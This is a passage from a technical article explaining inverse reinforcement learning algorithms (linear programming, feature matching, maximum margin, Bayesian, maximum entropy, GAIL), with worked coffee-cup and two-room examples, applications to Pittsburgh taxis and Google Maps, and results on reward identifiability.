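2. Use a linear programme to find the weights under which the expert's return beats that of the other policy by the most, with shortfalls again counting double.
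3. Find the best policy for the reward with these weights.
4. Add it to the list of policies that the expert has to beat, and go back to step 2.

The coffee cup from the opening example can serve as a test. On the recorded detour, the discounted totals were 0.18 for nearness to the laptop and 2.71 for transit, the time before the cup arrives. On the straight route over the laptop, they were 0.9 and 1.9. Suppose the robot can also leave the cup on the counter forever, which gives totals of 0 and 10. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the straight route is the starting policy.

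| Round | Policies to beat | Nearness weight | Transit weight | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight route | −1 | +1 | Leave the cup on the counter |
| 2 | Straight route, cup on the counter | −1 | −1 | Straight route |
| 6 | Straight route (five times), cup on the counter | −1 | −0.89 | Detour and straight route tie |

The detour is slower than the straight route as well as further from the laptop, so the first round rewards slowness. The best policy under that reward never delivers the coffee, which shows that the reward is wrong. In round 2 the detour beats this policy by 7.11 and loses to the straight route by 0.09. Even counted double, that loss is too small to matter to the total. Each later round adds the straight route to the list again, until its comparison carries enough weight to change the answer. By round 6 nearness counts 1.125 times as much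 as transit, exactly the ratio at which the detour and the straight route tie.

Vaidyanath describes repeating the process until the designer is "satisfied". When to stop matters a good deal here, because a designer who stops after two rounds gets a robot that carries coffee over the keyboard. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the algorithm not very practical, but an important first step.

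### The three experiments

Each algorithm had a small test problem. The programmer Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, gives the settings and has run all three again.

The first experiment used a grid of five by five squares. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the episode ends. It can move in four directions, but each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The aim was to recover the reward from the policy and the dynamics. The Gradient reproduces results from the original paper in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ rises. In the rerun, the programme closely approximated the true reward.

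The second was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car got there. The learner could use only rewards that depend on the car's position, built from 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves. According to the slides *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, Ng and Russell divided position and speed into a 120 by 120 grid to get a model of the dynamics, and checked the conditions at 5,000 states. Shaz-5 reports a reward that captures the structure of the true one.

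The test with recorded trajectories used a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves 0.2 at a time, with some noise, in a 1-by-1 square, and only a 0.2-by-0.2 corner carries a reward. The features were two-dimensional bell curves. Shaz-5 calls the resulting solutions reasonable.

These tests show that the mathematics works as intended, but the conditions favored the method. In both grids the true reward was zero almost everywhere, and a preference for small and sparse rewards is good at finding rewards of that kind. In the rerun, the demonstrations on the first grid came from a trained agent rather than a person, who would have habits and make mistakes.

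Ng and Russell left noise in the expert's choices to future work, and suggested looking for rewards that are consistent only within a region when the behaviour as a whole is far from optimal. Zhu and colleagues similarly divide behaviour by time. In their second example, a snake in a grid chases a reward that jumps to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. No fixed reward explains the whole chase, and the original programme would probably return zero. Zhu and colleagues cut the recording at each jump and infer a separate reward for each piece. They give their program the times of the jumps, but with a real animal someone would have to detect them.

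### Is the reward the best definition of a task?

Ng and Russell describe the reward as "succinct, robust, and transferable", but each adjective depends on different assumptions, some much safer than others.

The claim that a reward is succinct is easiest to defend for tasks that need planning. The reward in chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a good policy has to cover more positions than anyone could list. Course slides from McGill University (2024) claim only that the reward in such tasks is often much more succinct than the optimal policy. In the two-room house the reward isn't more succinct, since it is two numbers and the policy is two actions. A reward can also restate the whole policy at the same length. Rawat and Rust mention that in models with random choices, the logarithm of each action's probability is itself a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

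A short reward also leaves the agent to do most of the work of figuring out how to act. To play chess with it, an agent needs the rules and a great deal of computation, while a finished policy gives the move immediately. The compact alternative to a policy is therefore the goal together with a model of the world and a way to plan with both.

Some researchers infer from this compactness that people should give machines goals rather than train their decisions directly. Paul Christiano disagrees in *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on the website Arbital. He had proposed training agents to take the action that a human overseer would most approve of, and had met three objections: that goals are simpler to represent and so easier to learn; that data about the world and about what people want is plentiful, while feedback on single decisions is hard to get; and that an agent that seeks approval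 can never decide better than its overseer.

Christiano answers with a thought experiment about someone who has to earn the approval of an alien overseer. One sensible strategy is to watch the aliens, use IRL to work out what they value, and help them get it. An agent trained for approval can do the same, so it gets the benefit of a compact goal without anyone making that goal its target. It needs little feedback, only enough to confirm that the overseer likes actions with good results. The agent treats the inferred reward as only an estimate, so it can choose a different action if it expects people to object to the one with the highest inferred reward.

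This reply seems right about compactness, since goals can be a good way to represent behaviour without being what a designer should train for. But it assumes the learner can infer goals by itself, which ALVINN, with its five hidden units, could not. Christiano's answer to the third objection is also more of a hope than a proof. The overseer would judge actions with the help of another agent of the same kind, and the method works only as long as the two together can evaluate what the agent does. He is equally unsure about using IRL to exceed human ability, which involves separating the rational part of human decisions from the errors and keeping only the rational part.

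Whether a reward is "robust" and "transferable" depends on it staying the same when the surroundings change. If the floor becomes slippery, a policy that passes the laptop by a hand's breadth is no longer safe, but spilling coffee on a laptop is as bad as before. Many practical rewards, however, depend on the original surroundings. The cup example penalized being near the laptop as a proxy for the risk of a spill. If the cup has a lid, that penalty is wrong, although the person's wishes haven't changed. A reward for what people care about in itself would still be right with the lid on, but what they care about is harder to measure, and the features have to include it.

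The robot also has to turn the old reward into a new policy. *BC-IRL* (2023) tested this in simulated robot tasks by carrying over only the learned reward and training a fresh policy in the new setting. This worked better than carrying over the learned policy, and better than imitation methods that learn no reward, so the claim has experimental support. However, rewards from other IRL methods generalised less well. The fresh policy also needed practice in the new setting, which a robot in someone's kitchen may not get.

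The weakest assumption is that the learner has found the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide class of methods cannot guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer robustly to new dynamics, even if they differ only slightly from the old ones. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) seeks guarantees by having the learner observe several experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics.

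Suppose room B in the three-room house is locked. The person may like C nearly as much as B and dislike A, but the programme gave A and C the same reward, so a robot using it has no reason to prefer either. The equal rewards came from the penalty and the margin, because nobody had seen the person choose between A and C.

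## Choosing one reward among many that fit

Ng and Russell used a linear programme to choose among the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour. They preferred rewards that were small and that made the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, though the behaviour itself gave no evidence for either preference. Later researchers proposed other ways to choose, and Abbeel and Ng showed that an apprentice can sometimes learn a task without choosing a single reward.

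### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and looked for a policy whose feature expectations μ are close to the demonstrator's, μ_E. The proof that this is enough takes two lines. If w is the unknown list of true weights, the gap between the two expected returns is

|w·μ_E − w·μ| = |w·(μ_E − μ)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ‖ ≤ ε

The first line holds because an expected return is the weighted sum of the feature expectations. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality when the weights have length at most 1 and the feature expectations are within ε of each other.

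The simpler of their two algorithms finds a matching policy like this:

1. Start with any policy, and call its feature expectations m.
2. Use the difference μ_E − m as the reward weights.
3. Find the best policy for that reward and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from m to this new point, and move m to the place on the line nearest to μ_E.
5. Go back to step 2 until m is within ε of μ_E.

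A point between two policies stands for a mixture of them. Before each run, the robot tosses a biased coin to choose which policy to follow for the whole run.

In the coffee-cup task, the recorded detour has totals of 0.18 for nearness to the laptop and 2.71 for transit. Starting from the straight route, which has totals of 0.9 and 1.9, the first weights are −0.72 and +0.81. The best policy under these weights is to leave the cup on the counter forever, as in the first round of Ng and Russell's method. The nearest mixture leaves the cup there on 11 per cent of mornings and takes the straight route on the rest, for totals of 0.80 and 2.78. The next weights are −0.62 and −0.07, which make the detour the best policy, so the algorithm stops. Ng and Russell's method needed six rounds to reach a tie. The final weights make nearness count nine times as much as transit, but that ratio isn't an estimate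 of what the person cares about. Any ratio between 1.125 and about 40 would have produced the same detour, and above that range leaving the cup on the counter is best.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, k, and not on the number of states. With probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

of them. For 15 features, 95 per cent confidence and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, this comes to about 19,000.

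In their driving experiment, a simulated car travelled along a three-lane motorway faster than all the other traffic, and could also leave the road on either side. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

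| Style | Demonstrator's time in collision | Robot's time in collision | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.11 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

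The last two drivers spent equally long in collision, but only one of them was aiming at the other cars, and the learned weights reflect this. The theory guarantees performance, but not that the weights will reflect what a driver was aiming for. Nobody could measure performance here, because the driver had no written reward to score it by.

In a test on a 128-by-128 grid with a known reward, the algorithm came close to the expert's return after a few demonstrations, while a method that copied the expert's action in each square needed far more. The reward had 64 weights, one for each block of squares, whereas a policy has to specify an action for each of the 16,384 squares.

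A robot can match the person's feature averages and still behave quite differently. Suppose it carries the cup straight over the laptop one morning in five and keeps completely clear of it on the others. Its average nearness total is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, the same as the person's, and if its clear routes are slightly longer than the detour, the average transit totals match too. The robot and the person then earn the same average reward for any weights on these two features. The owner would probably still consider the robot worse, and would be right if passing directly over a laptop is more than five times as bad as passing beside it.

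### Margins that grow with the mistake

A designer who wants a planner to find new routes needs a reward, not only a policy that matches. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on outdoor robots, where it is often clear which way the robot should go but much harder to write costs that make a planner go there. They looked for costs that make the demonstrated route cheaper than every other route by a margin. The margin depends on how far the other route departs from the demonstration:

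cost(demonstration) ≤ cost(other route) − loss(other route) + slack

The loss might count the squares where a route differs from the demonstration. A route that cuts one corner then needs to score only slightly worse than the demonstration, but one through a pond on the far side of the field needs to score much worse. The slack allows violations of these requirements but adds a penalty for them.

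There are too many routes to list, but the algorithm needs only the one that violates its condition most. A fast planner such as A* can find it by searching for the lowest cost minus loss. The algorithm then raises the cost of that route's features, lowers the cost of the demonstration's features, and runs the planner again. One could write the whole problem as a single quadratic programme, but solving it directly would be impractical, according to *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006). A follow-up, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), adds new features during training and extends the method to walking robots.

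Inconsistent people make this difficult. If a driver takes the toll road on Monday and the free road on Tuesday, no reward function can score each road higher than the other by a margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such inconsistency is common, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's map lacks something the demonstrator could see.

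### A probability for each reward

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) doesn't pick a single reward. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × the product of P(a | s, R) over all recorded actions

Inferring a reward from a person's actions requires a model of how people choose. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that P(a | s, R), the probability that a person with reward R takes action a in state s, is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. A large α means that the person rarely makes mistakes. The model allows for some variation, such as a driver who occasionally takes a different road, but real people also depart from it in systematic ways.

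Suppose a person carrying the cup has only two routes, the transit weight is −1, and α is 1. The nearness weight is 0, −2 or −5, and each value has a prior probability of one third. The table gives the posterior probabilities.

| Nearness weight | Chance of taking the detour | Probability after one detour | After ten detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 16% | Below 0.01% |
| −2 | 65% | 34% | 2% |
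| −5 | 94% | 50% | 98% |

Ten detours make it very unlikely that the person is indifferent to the laptop, but they don't limit how strongly the person might care about it, so only the prior can make a weight of −2,000 improbable.

A robot that has to act can use the average of the possible rewards over the posterior. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the optimal policy for that average reward is also the policy that does best on average over the posterior. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because there are too many possible rewards to list, so the method samples them from the posterior and has to recompute Q* for each new candidate. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had only made this work in fairly simple environments, such as those with few discrete states.

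### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues went back to matching features. Many probability distributions over paths have the same feature averages as the demonstrator, including the one for the robot that crosses the laptop one morning in five. They proposed using the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the paths as evenly as the averages allow. Any other choice would favour some paths more than matching the averages requires.

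In a world without chance, this distribution has a simple form:

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the list of the path's feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, the algorithm makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. If f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature list, the average log probability is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z. The derivative of log Z is the model's own average feature list, so

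∇L = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The gradient is the expert's features minus the model's. If real drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. If each action has only one possible outcome, gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

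#### Working out the price of an hour

Suppose that 73 per cent of drivers pay a $3 toll to save 10 minutes, and on another trip 66 per cent pay $1 to save 5. With only two routes, the formula becomes the logit model, in which the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward. If a minute is worth a and a dollar is worth b,

log(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99 = 10a − 3b

log(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66 = 5a − b

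The solution is about 0.20 per minute and 0.33 per dollar. A minute is therefore worth 60 cents and an hour about $36.

Gradient steps reach the answer less directly. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that half the drivers take each route. If the two trips are equally common, the predicted average saving is 3.75 minutes, while the real drivers save 5.3, so the first step raises the value of a minute saved. The real drivers also pay $1.43 on average, compared with a predicted $1, so the same step makes paying a toll count as a benefit in itself. Later steps reverse this, once the value of time is high enough to explain why drivers pay the tolls.

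The size of the weights shows how consistently people choose. Doubling both weights would leave the value of an hour at $36, but 88 per cent of drivers would then pay the $3 toll. The estimate of $36 is also sensitive to sampling error, which is normally about two points in a sample of 500 drivers. If the second figure were 64 per cent instead of 66, an hour would be worth about $56, and at 68 per cent it would be worth about $30.

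#### What counts as one route

Ziebart and colleagues objected to the choice model in Bayesian IRL because it compares actions one junction at a time. In their example, three equally good roads lead from A to B. One leaves A by itself, and the other two begin as a single road that forks later. The Bayesian IRL model gives the separate road half of the drivers and each of the others a quarter. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, so the shares change. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a third in both directions.

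Equal shares aren't always right either. If the toll road in the earlier example gets a second, nearly identical slip road, the maximum-entropy model counts two toll routes, and their combined share rises from 73 to 84 per cent although drivers have gained nothing. Economists call a version of this the red-bus, blue-bus problem. How many routes the model should count depends on which ones drivers regard as different, and the road map doesn't show that.

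### Why a random world needs causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues accounted for chance by multiplying each path's probability by the probability of its chance events. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other cases it can be badly wrong, because it treats good luck as something a driver can choose.

Suppose a short cut is clear one day in ten, with a return of 5, and jammed on the other nine, with a return of −5, while the main road always returns 0. The short cut's average return is −4, so few sensible people would use it. But the path formula gives the short cut a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵, or about 14.8, and the main road a weight of e⁰ = 1, so it predicts that 94 per cent of drivers will take the short cut. A learner that used this model and saw almost everyone avoid the short cut would infer that drivers strongly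 dislike the road itself, when they were only avoiding the jams.

Ziebart's doctoral thesis (2010) corrected this with causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the world's chance events. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the first part, and measures the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. The resulting policy comes from three equations:

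Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These equations resemble the ordinary Bellman equations, but with a smoothed maximum. The average over next states now comes before the exponential, so lucky outcomes no longer dominate the value. The short cut has a Q of −4, and the model predicts that fewer than 2 per cent of drivers will take it. The gradient is still the expert's features minus the model's.

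### The economists' version

Rust had already derived these three equations in the 1980s for his model of sequential decisions, which economists call dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a full proof that the two models are the same.

In the economic version, a driver takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is Rust's random term for the driver's private reasons. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and mean 0, the probability of each action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). The best option, including its random term, is worth log Σ exp Q(s, a) on average.

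In the maximum-entropy version, the driver has no private reasons and picks a set of probabilities q to maximise

Σ q(a)Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0, where η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So q(a) is again proportional to exp Q(s, a), and substituting it back gives a value of log Σ exp Q(s, a). Both versions have the same Bellman equation and the same policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

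The two models explain the driver's behavior differently. In both, having two equally good routes raises the driver's value by log 2, or 0.69, over having either one alone, which is worth about $2 at the weights from the toll example. In the economic model, the driver gains by choosing whichever route suits them that day, while in the other they gain because they enjoy being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about entropy for its own sake, and the economic model's account of a driver is more believable. The difference also matters for a robot. It doesn't have the driver's private reasons, so it gains nothing by imitating the randomness they cause, and it should normally take the route with the highest learned reward.

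### The cost of solving the task again and again

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, these methods solve a complete planning problem every time they change the weights, sometimes hundreds of times. Dvijotham and Todorov wrote in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010) that every earlier IRL method they knew of had this inner loop. They doubted that such methods would ever scale to interesting physical systems, citing helicopter aerobatics, where Abbeel's group had given up on apprenticeship learning and recorded human pilots' trajectories instead.

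Economists had met the same obstacle. Rust's estimator searches over weights in an outer loop and solves the Bellman equation in an inner one. Rawat and Rust explain that the operations in each step of the usual inner solver grow with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states require a thousand times as many operations. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this repeated work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to calculate the future value of each action. With K features and a linear reward, their method solves K + 1 sets of linear equations once, at the start. Their estimates are less precise because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the weights.

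Dvijotham and Todorov avoided the loop by inferring the value function first and calculating the rewards from it with a formula. The formula applies only when the agent can choose any probabilities for the next state and is penalized more the further they are from what would happen without control. They also showed that maximum-entropy IRL solves the inverse of one such problem, in which all next states are equally likely without control. On their test grids, maximum-entropy IRL gave the same answer as their method but took about 20 times as long.

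#### Guided cost learning

In maximum-entropy IRL, the expensive quantity is Z, the sum over all possible paths. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates it from a sample. If a sampling policy produces path τ with probability q(τ), then

Z ≈ the average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) over the sampled paths

Dividing by q corrects for the paths that the sampler picks too often. The estimate is right on average for any sampler that can reach every path, but a poor sampler makes it useless in practice. Suppose there are 1,000 paths, one with exp(R) = 1,000 and the others with exp(R) = 1, so that Z is 1,999. If a sampler picks 50 paths uniformly, it will miss the good path 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate of Z will then be 1,000. If the sampler instead picks the good path half of the time and otherwise picks uniformly among the rest, even one sample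 gives a close estimate: 2,000 from the good path or 1,998 from any other.

A good sampler takes high-reward paths often, which is also what reinforcement learning trains a policy to do. Guided cost learning therefore uses a policy as its sampler. It improves the policy a little under the current reward, samples some paths, uses them to improve the reward, and repeats. The algorithm still has to solve the forward problem, but it does so once, gradually, while the reward is changing. It needs no model of the dynamics because the robot or a simulator supplies the paths. The reward can be a neural network. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements, although its derivation assumes deterministic dynamics. The adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL also alternate between training a policy and training a model that evaluates its behaviour.

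### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Road networks suit IRL because the dynamics are known and many people record their trips. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the roads around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. They learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

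The models predicted each trip's route from its start and end. The simplest baseline always predicted the fastest route, based on the speed of each road.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction choice, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

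The maximum-entropy model's lead was statistically significant on both measures, but it was small over the junction-by-junction model, which used the choice rule from Bayesian IRL. Nearly half of the trips differed from the best model's prediction by more than a tenth of their length. The test measured how well the models predict taxi drivers' routes, not whether passengers would prefer the routes.

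### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to a road network with 200 million states. The 110 million training trips came from people using the app's navigation over two weeks. Training the largest reward model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, with the work split among many.

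The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in exact matches, which are trips where the recommended route was the same as the driver's from start to finish. The baseline was predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, because worldwide data did not exist.

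On a more lenient measure, the overlap between the recommended and actual routes, the worldwide figure for cars rose only from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent. Some drivers were presumably following routes that the old system had suggested, since they were using Google's navigation. This would favour the baseline, so the true improvement may be larger than measured.

The nine-city test compared the rules for choosing a reward on equal terms. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for cars; the hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7. The worldwide version of the linear model has 3,900 parameters. The largest model has 360 million, nearly all of which are separate adjustments for single road segments.

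| Rule | Linear reward | One adjustment per road segment | Neural network plus adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian, most probable reward only | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The last row is Barnes and colleagues' method, which compares all routes for the next H steps and assumes the best route after that. With H at zero it becomes maximum-margin planning, with H at 1 it uses the Bayesian choice model, and with no limit it becomes maximum entropy. An H of 10 gave the best accuracy, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, carefully for the next few turns and roughly for the rest.

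But the choice among rules that allow for inconsistent drivers makes little difference. The last three rows are within half a point of each other in every column, while moving from the linear reward to the largest model adds almost five points.

The application also supports part of Ng and Russell's case for rewards. Google can calculate the reward of every road once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route to any destination. A table of rewards needs one number for each state and action, whereas a table of policies would need one for each combination of state, action and destination, or 200 million times as many.

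The rewards transferred less well between places. On trips in Syracuse, New York, a model trained in Barcelona was 9 per cent less accurate than one trained locally. Drivers' preferences may differ between the two cities, but some of what the models learn is not a preference. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because of a large gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly went through it, so the model learned a large positive reward for that piece of road. The reward produced the right route by cancelling the mistake in the map, though drivers had no special liking for the road. If Google corrected the map and kept the reward, the app could start sending people through the gate when another road was better.

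## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

Some of the uncertainty about the reward discussed so far came from having few recordings or an imperfect demonstrator. But many rewards would still fit the behaviour even if the demonstrator were perfect and the learner knew the dynamics, the discount factor and exactly what the demonstrator does in every state. Two rewards that fit equally well can lead to opposite behaviour when the dynamics change.

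### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing what an optimal agent does. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The agent collects the potential of each state it enters and pays it back on leaving. With discounting, the two amounts cancel exactly, so over an endless trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every trajectory from the same start loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. This is true for any choice of potentials (as long as they are bounded) and under any dynamics.

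Designers use potential shaping to give a learning agent hints, such as a small reward for getting closer to a door, but it is a problem for a learner that infers the reward from behaviour. In a house with two rooms, A and B, a green button takes the agent to B and a red button takes it to A, whichever room it is in. Each step in B gives a reward of 1, each step in A gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is always to press green, which has a value of 10 from B and 9 from A. Using these two values as the potentials changes the rewards as follows.

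| Room and button | True reward | 0.9 × potential of next room | Potential of present room | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, green | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A, red | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| B, green | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| B, red | 1 | 8.1 | 10 | −0.9 |

The shaped reward no longer depends on the room. It amounts to a reward for pressing green, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly like one rewarded for being in B.

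Now somebody rewires the buttons so that green leads to A and red leads to B. An agent in A with the true reward presses red, moves to B and earns a return of 9. An agent with the shaped reward keeps pressing green and stays in A forever, with a true return of 0.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the learner had attached the shaped numbers to moves between rooms, with 0 for going from A to B and −0.9 for staying in A, the agent would have pressed red after the rewiring. The problem arises because the learner attached them to a state and an action, as many IRL methods do, so the reward includes the potential of whichever room came next under the old wiring.

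### How many rewards are left

If the demonstrator never makes a mistake, shaping is only part of the ambiguity. Every reward that makes a given policy optimal has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × the average of V(s′) − penalty(s, a)

where V can be any function of the state, and the penalty is zero for the demonstrator's action and zero or more for the others. Researchers call this collection the *feasible reward set*. In the house, pressing red could carry a penalty of 0.9, 0.001 or 1,000, and the demonstrator would press green every time.

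Someone who sometimes presses red reveals more about the reward. In the entropy-regularised model of choice used earlier to derive the maximum-causal-entropy policy, the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their values. With an entropy weight of 1, a person for whom green is worth 0.9 more than red presses green 71 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.001, they would press the two buttons almost equally often, and with a penalty of 1,000, they would almost never press red.

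What remains unknown then is exactly the shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces both π as the best policy and v as its value:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the average of v(s′)

Here λ is the weight on entropy. The proof combines two equations of the model, λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′). Eliminating Q gives the formula, with V in place of v. Any v works, because the only other condition is that the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which they already do.

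So two rewards lead to the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved essentially this in 2002 for the version of the model used in economics, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk reward values, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n degrees of freedom remain. More recordings would only give more precise estimates of the same probabilities.

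According to Cao and colleagues, the reward is hard to infer from behaviour because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the desirability of the state it leads to, and behaviour in one environment shows only the total.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues compared how much ambiguity remains after learning from different kinds of data with how much is acceptable for different uses. Any reward in the set will do for a robot that will only work in the original house, but not for one that may work in houses with different wiring.

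Assuming that the reward depends on the state alone, as is common, can also shrink the set. This is enough in the house, where the 71 per cent then implies that B is worth exactly 1 more than A, but it isn't always enough. Suppose someone spends each night at home or in a hotel, and each day at the office or on the beach. Their choices show how home compares with the hotel and the office with the beach, but they never choose between a night and a day. Adding an amount c to the reward for every night and subtracting c/γ from the reward for every day would therefore not change their behaviour.

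Cao and colleagues show that this is the only kind of obstacle when the outcome of every action is certain. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Behaviour determines a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states.

### GAIL: matching behaviour without a reward to keep

An apprentice that only has to perform well in the original surroundings does not need to know which reward the expert was pursuing. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents GAIL, a method that matches the expert's occupancy measure ρ, the discounted frequency of each state-action pair. An apprentice that matches ρ earns the expert's return under any reward, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method ensures this only for rewards built from chosen features.

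Ho and Ermon also proved that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to a single matching problem. In the notation of *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), the resulting policy is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

where H is the causal entropy and ψ* measures how far the robot's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The designer's preference among rewards, ψ, determines which measure of distance ψ* is. Requiring an exact match would be a mistake with real recordings. Most pairs of state and action never occur in them, and the robot would have to avoid every one of those pairs just because nobody had recorded it. GAIL therefore uses a gentler measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and estimates it with a classifier:

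1. The robot acts, and the computer records its states and actions.
2. A classifier D learns to give high scores to the expert's pairs and low scores to the robot's.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, with log D(s, a) as the reward.
4. The steps repeat until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

The robot needs trials but no model of the dynamics. The best possible classifier gives each pair the score ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). In the house, suppose the expert starts in A and always presses green. The expert's occupancy is 1 for green in A and 9 for green in B. A robot that presses buttons at random has occupancies of 2.75 and 2.25 for the same pairs, so the pairs score 0.27 and 0.8, while red scores 0 in both rooms. These scores correctly push the robot towards green.

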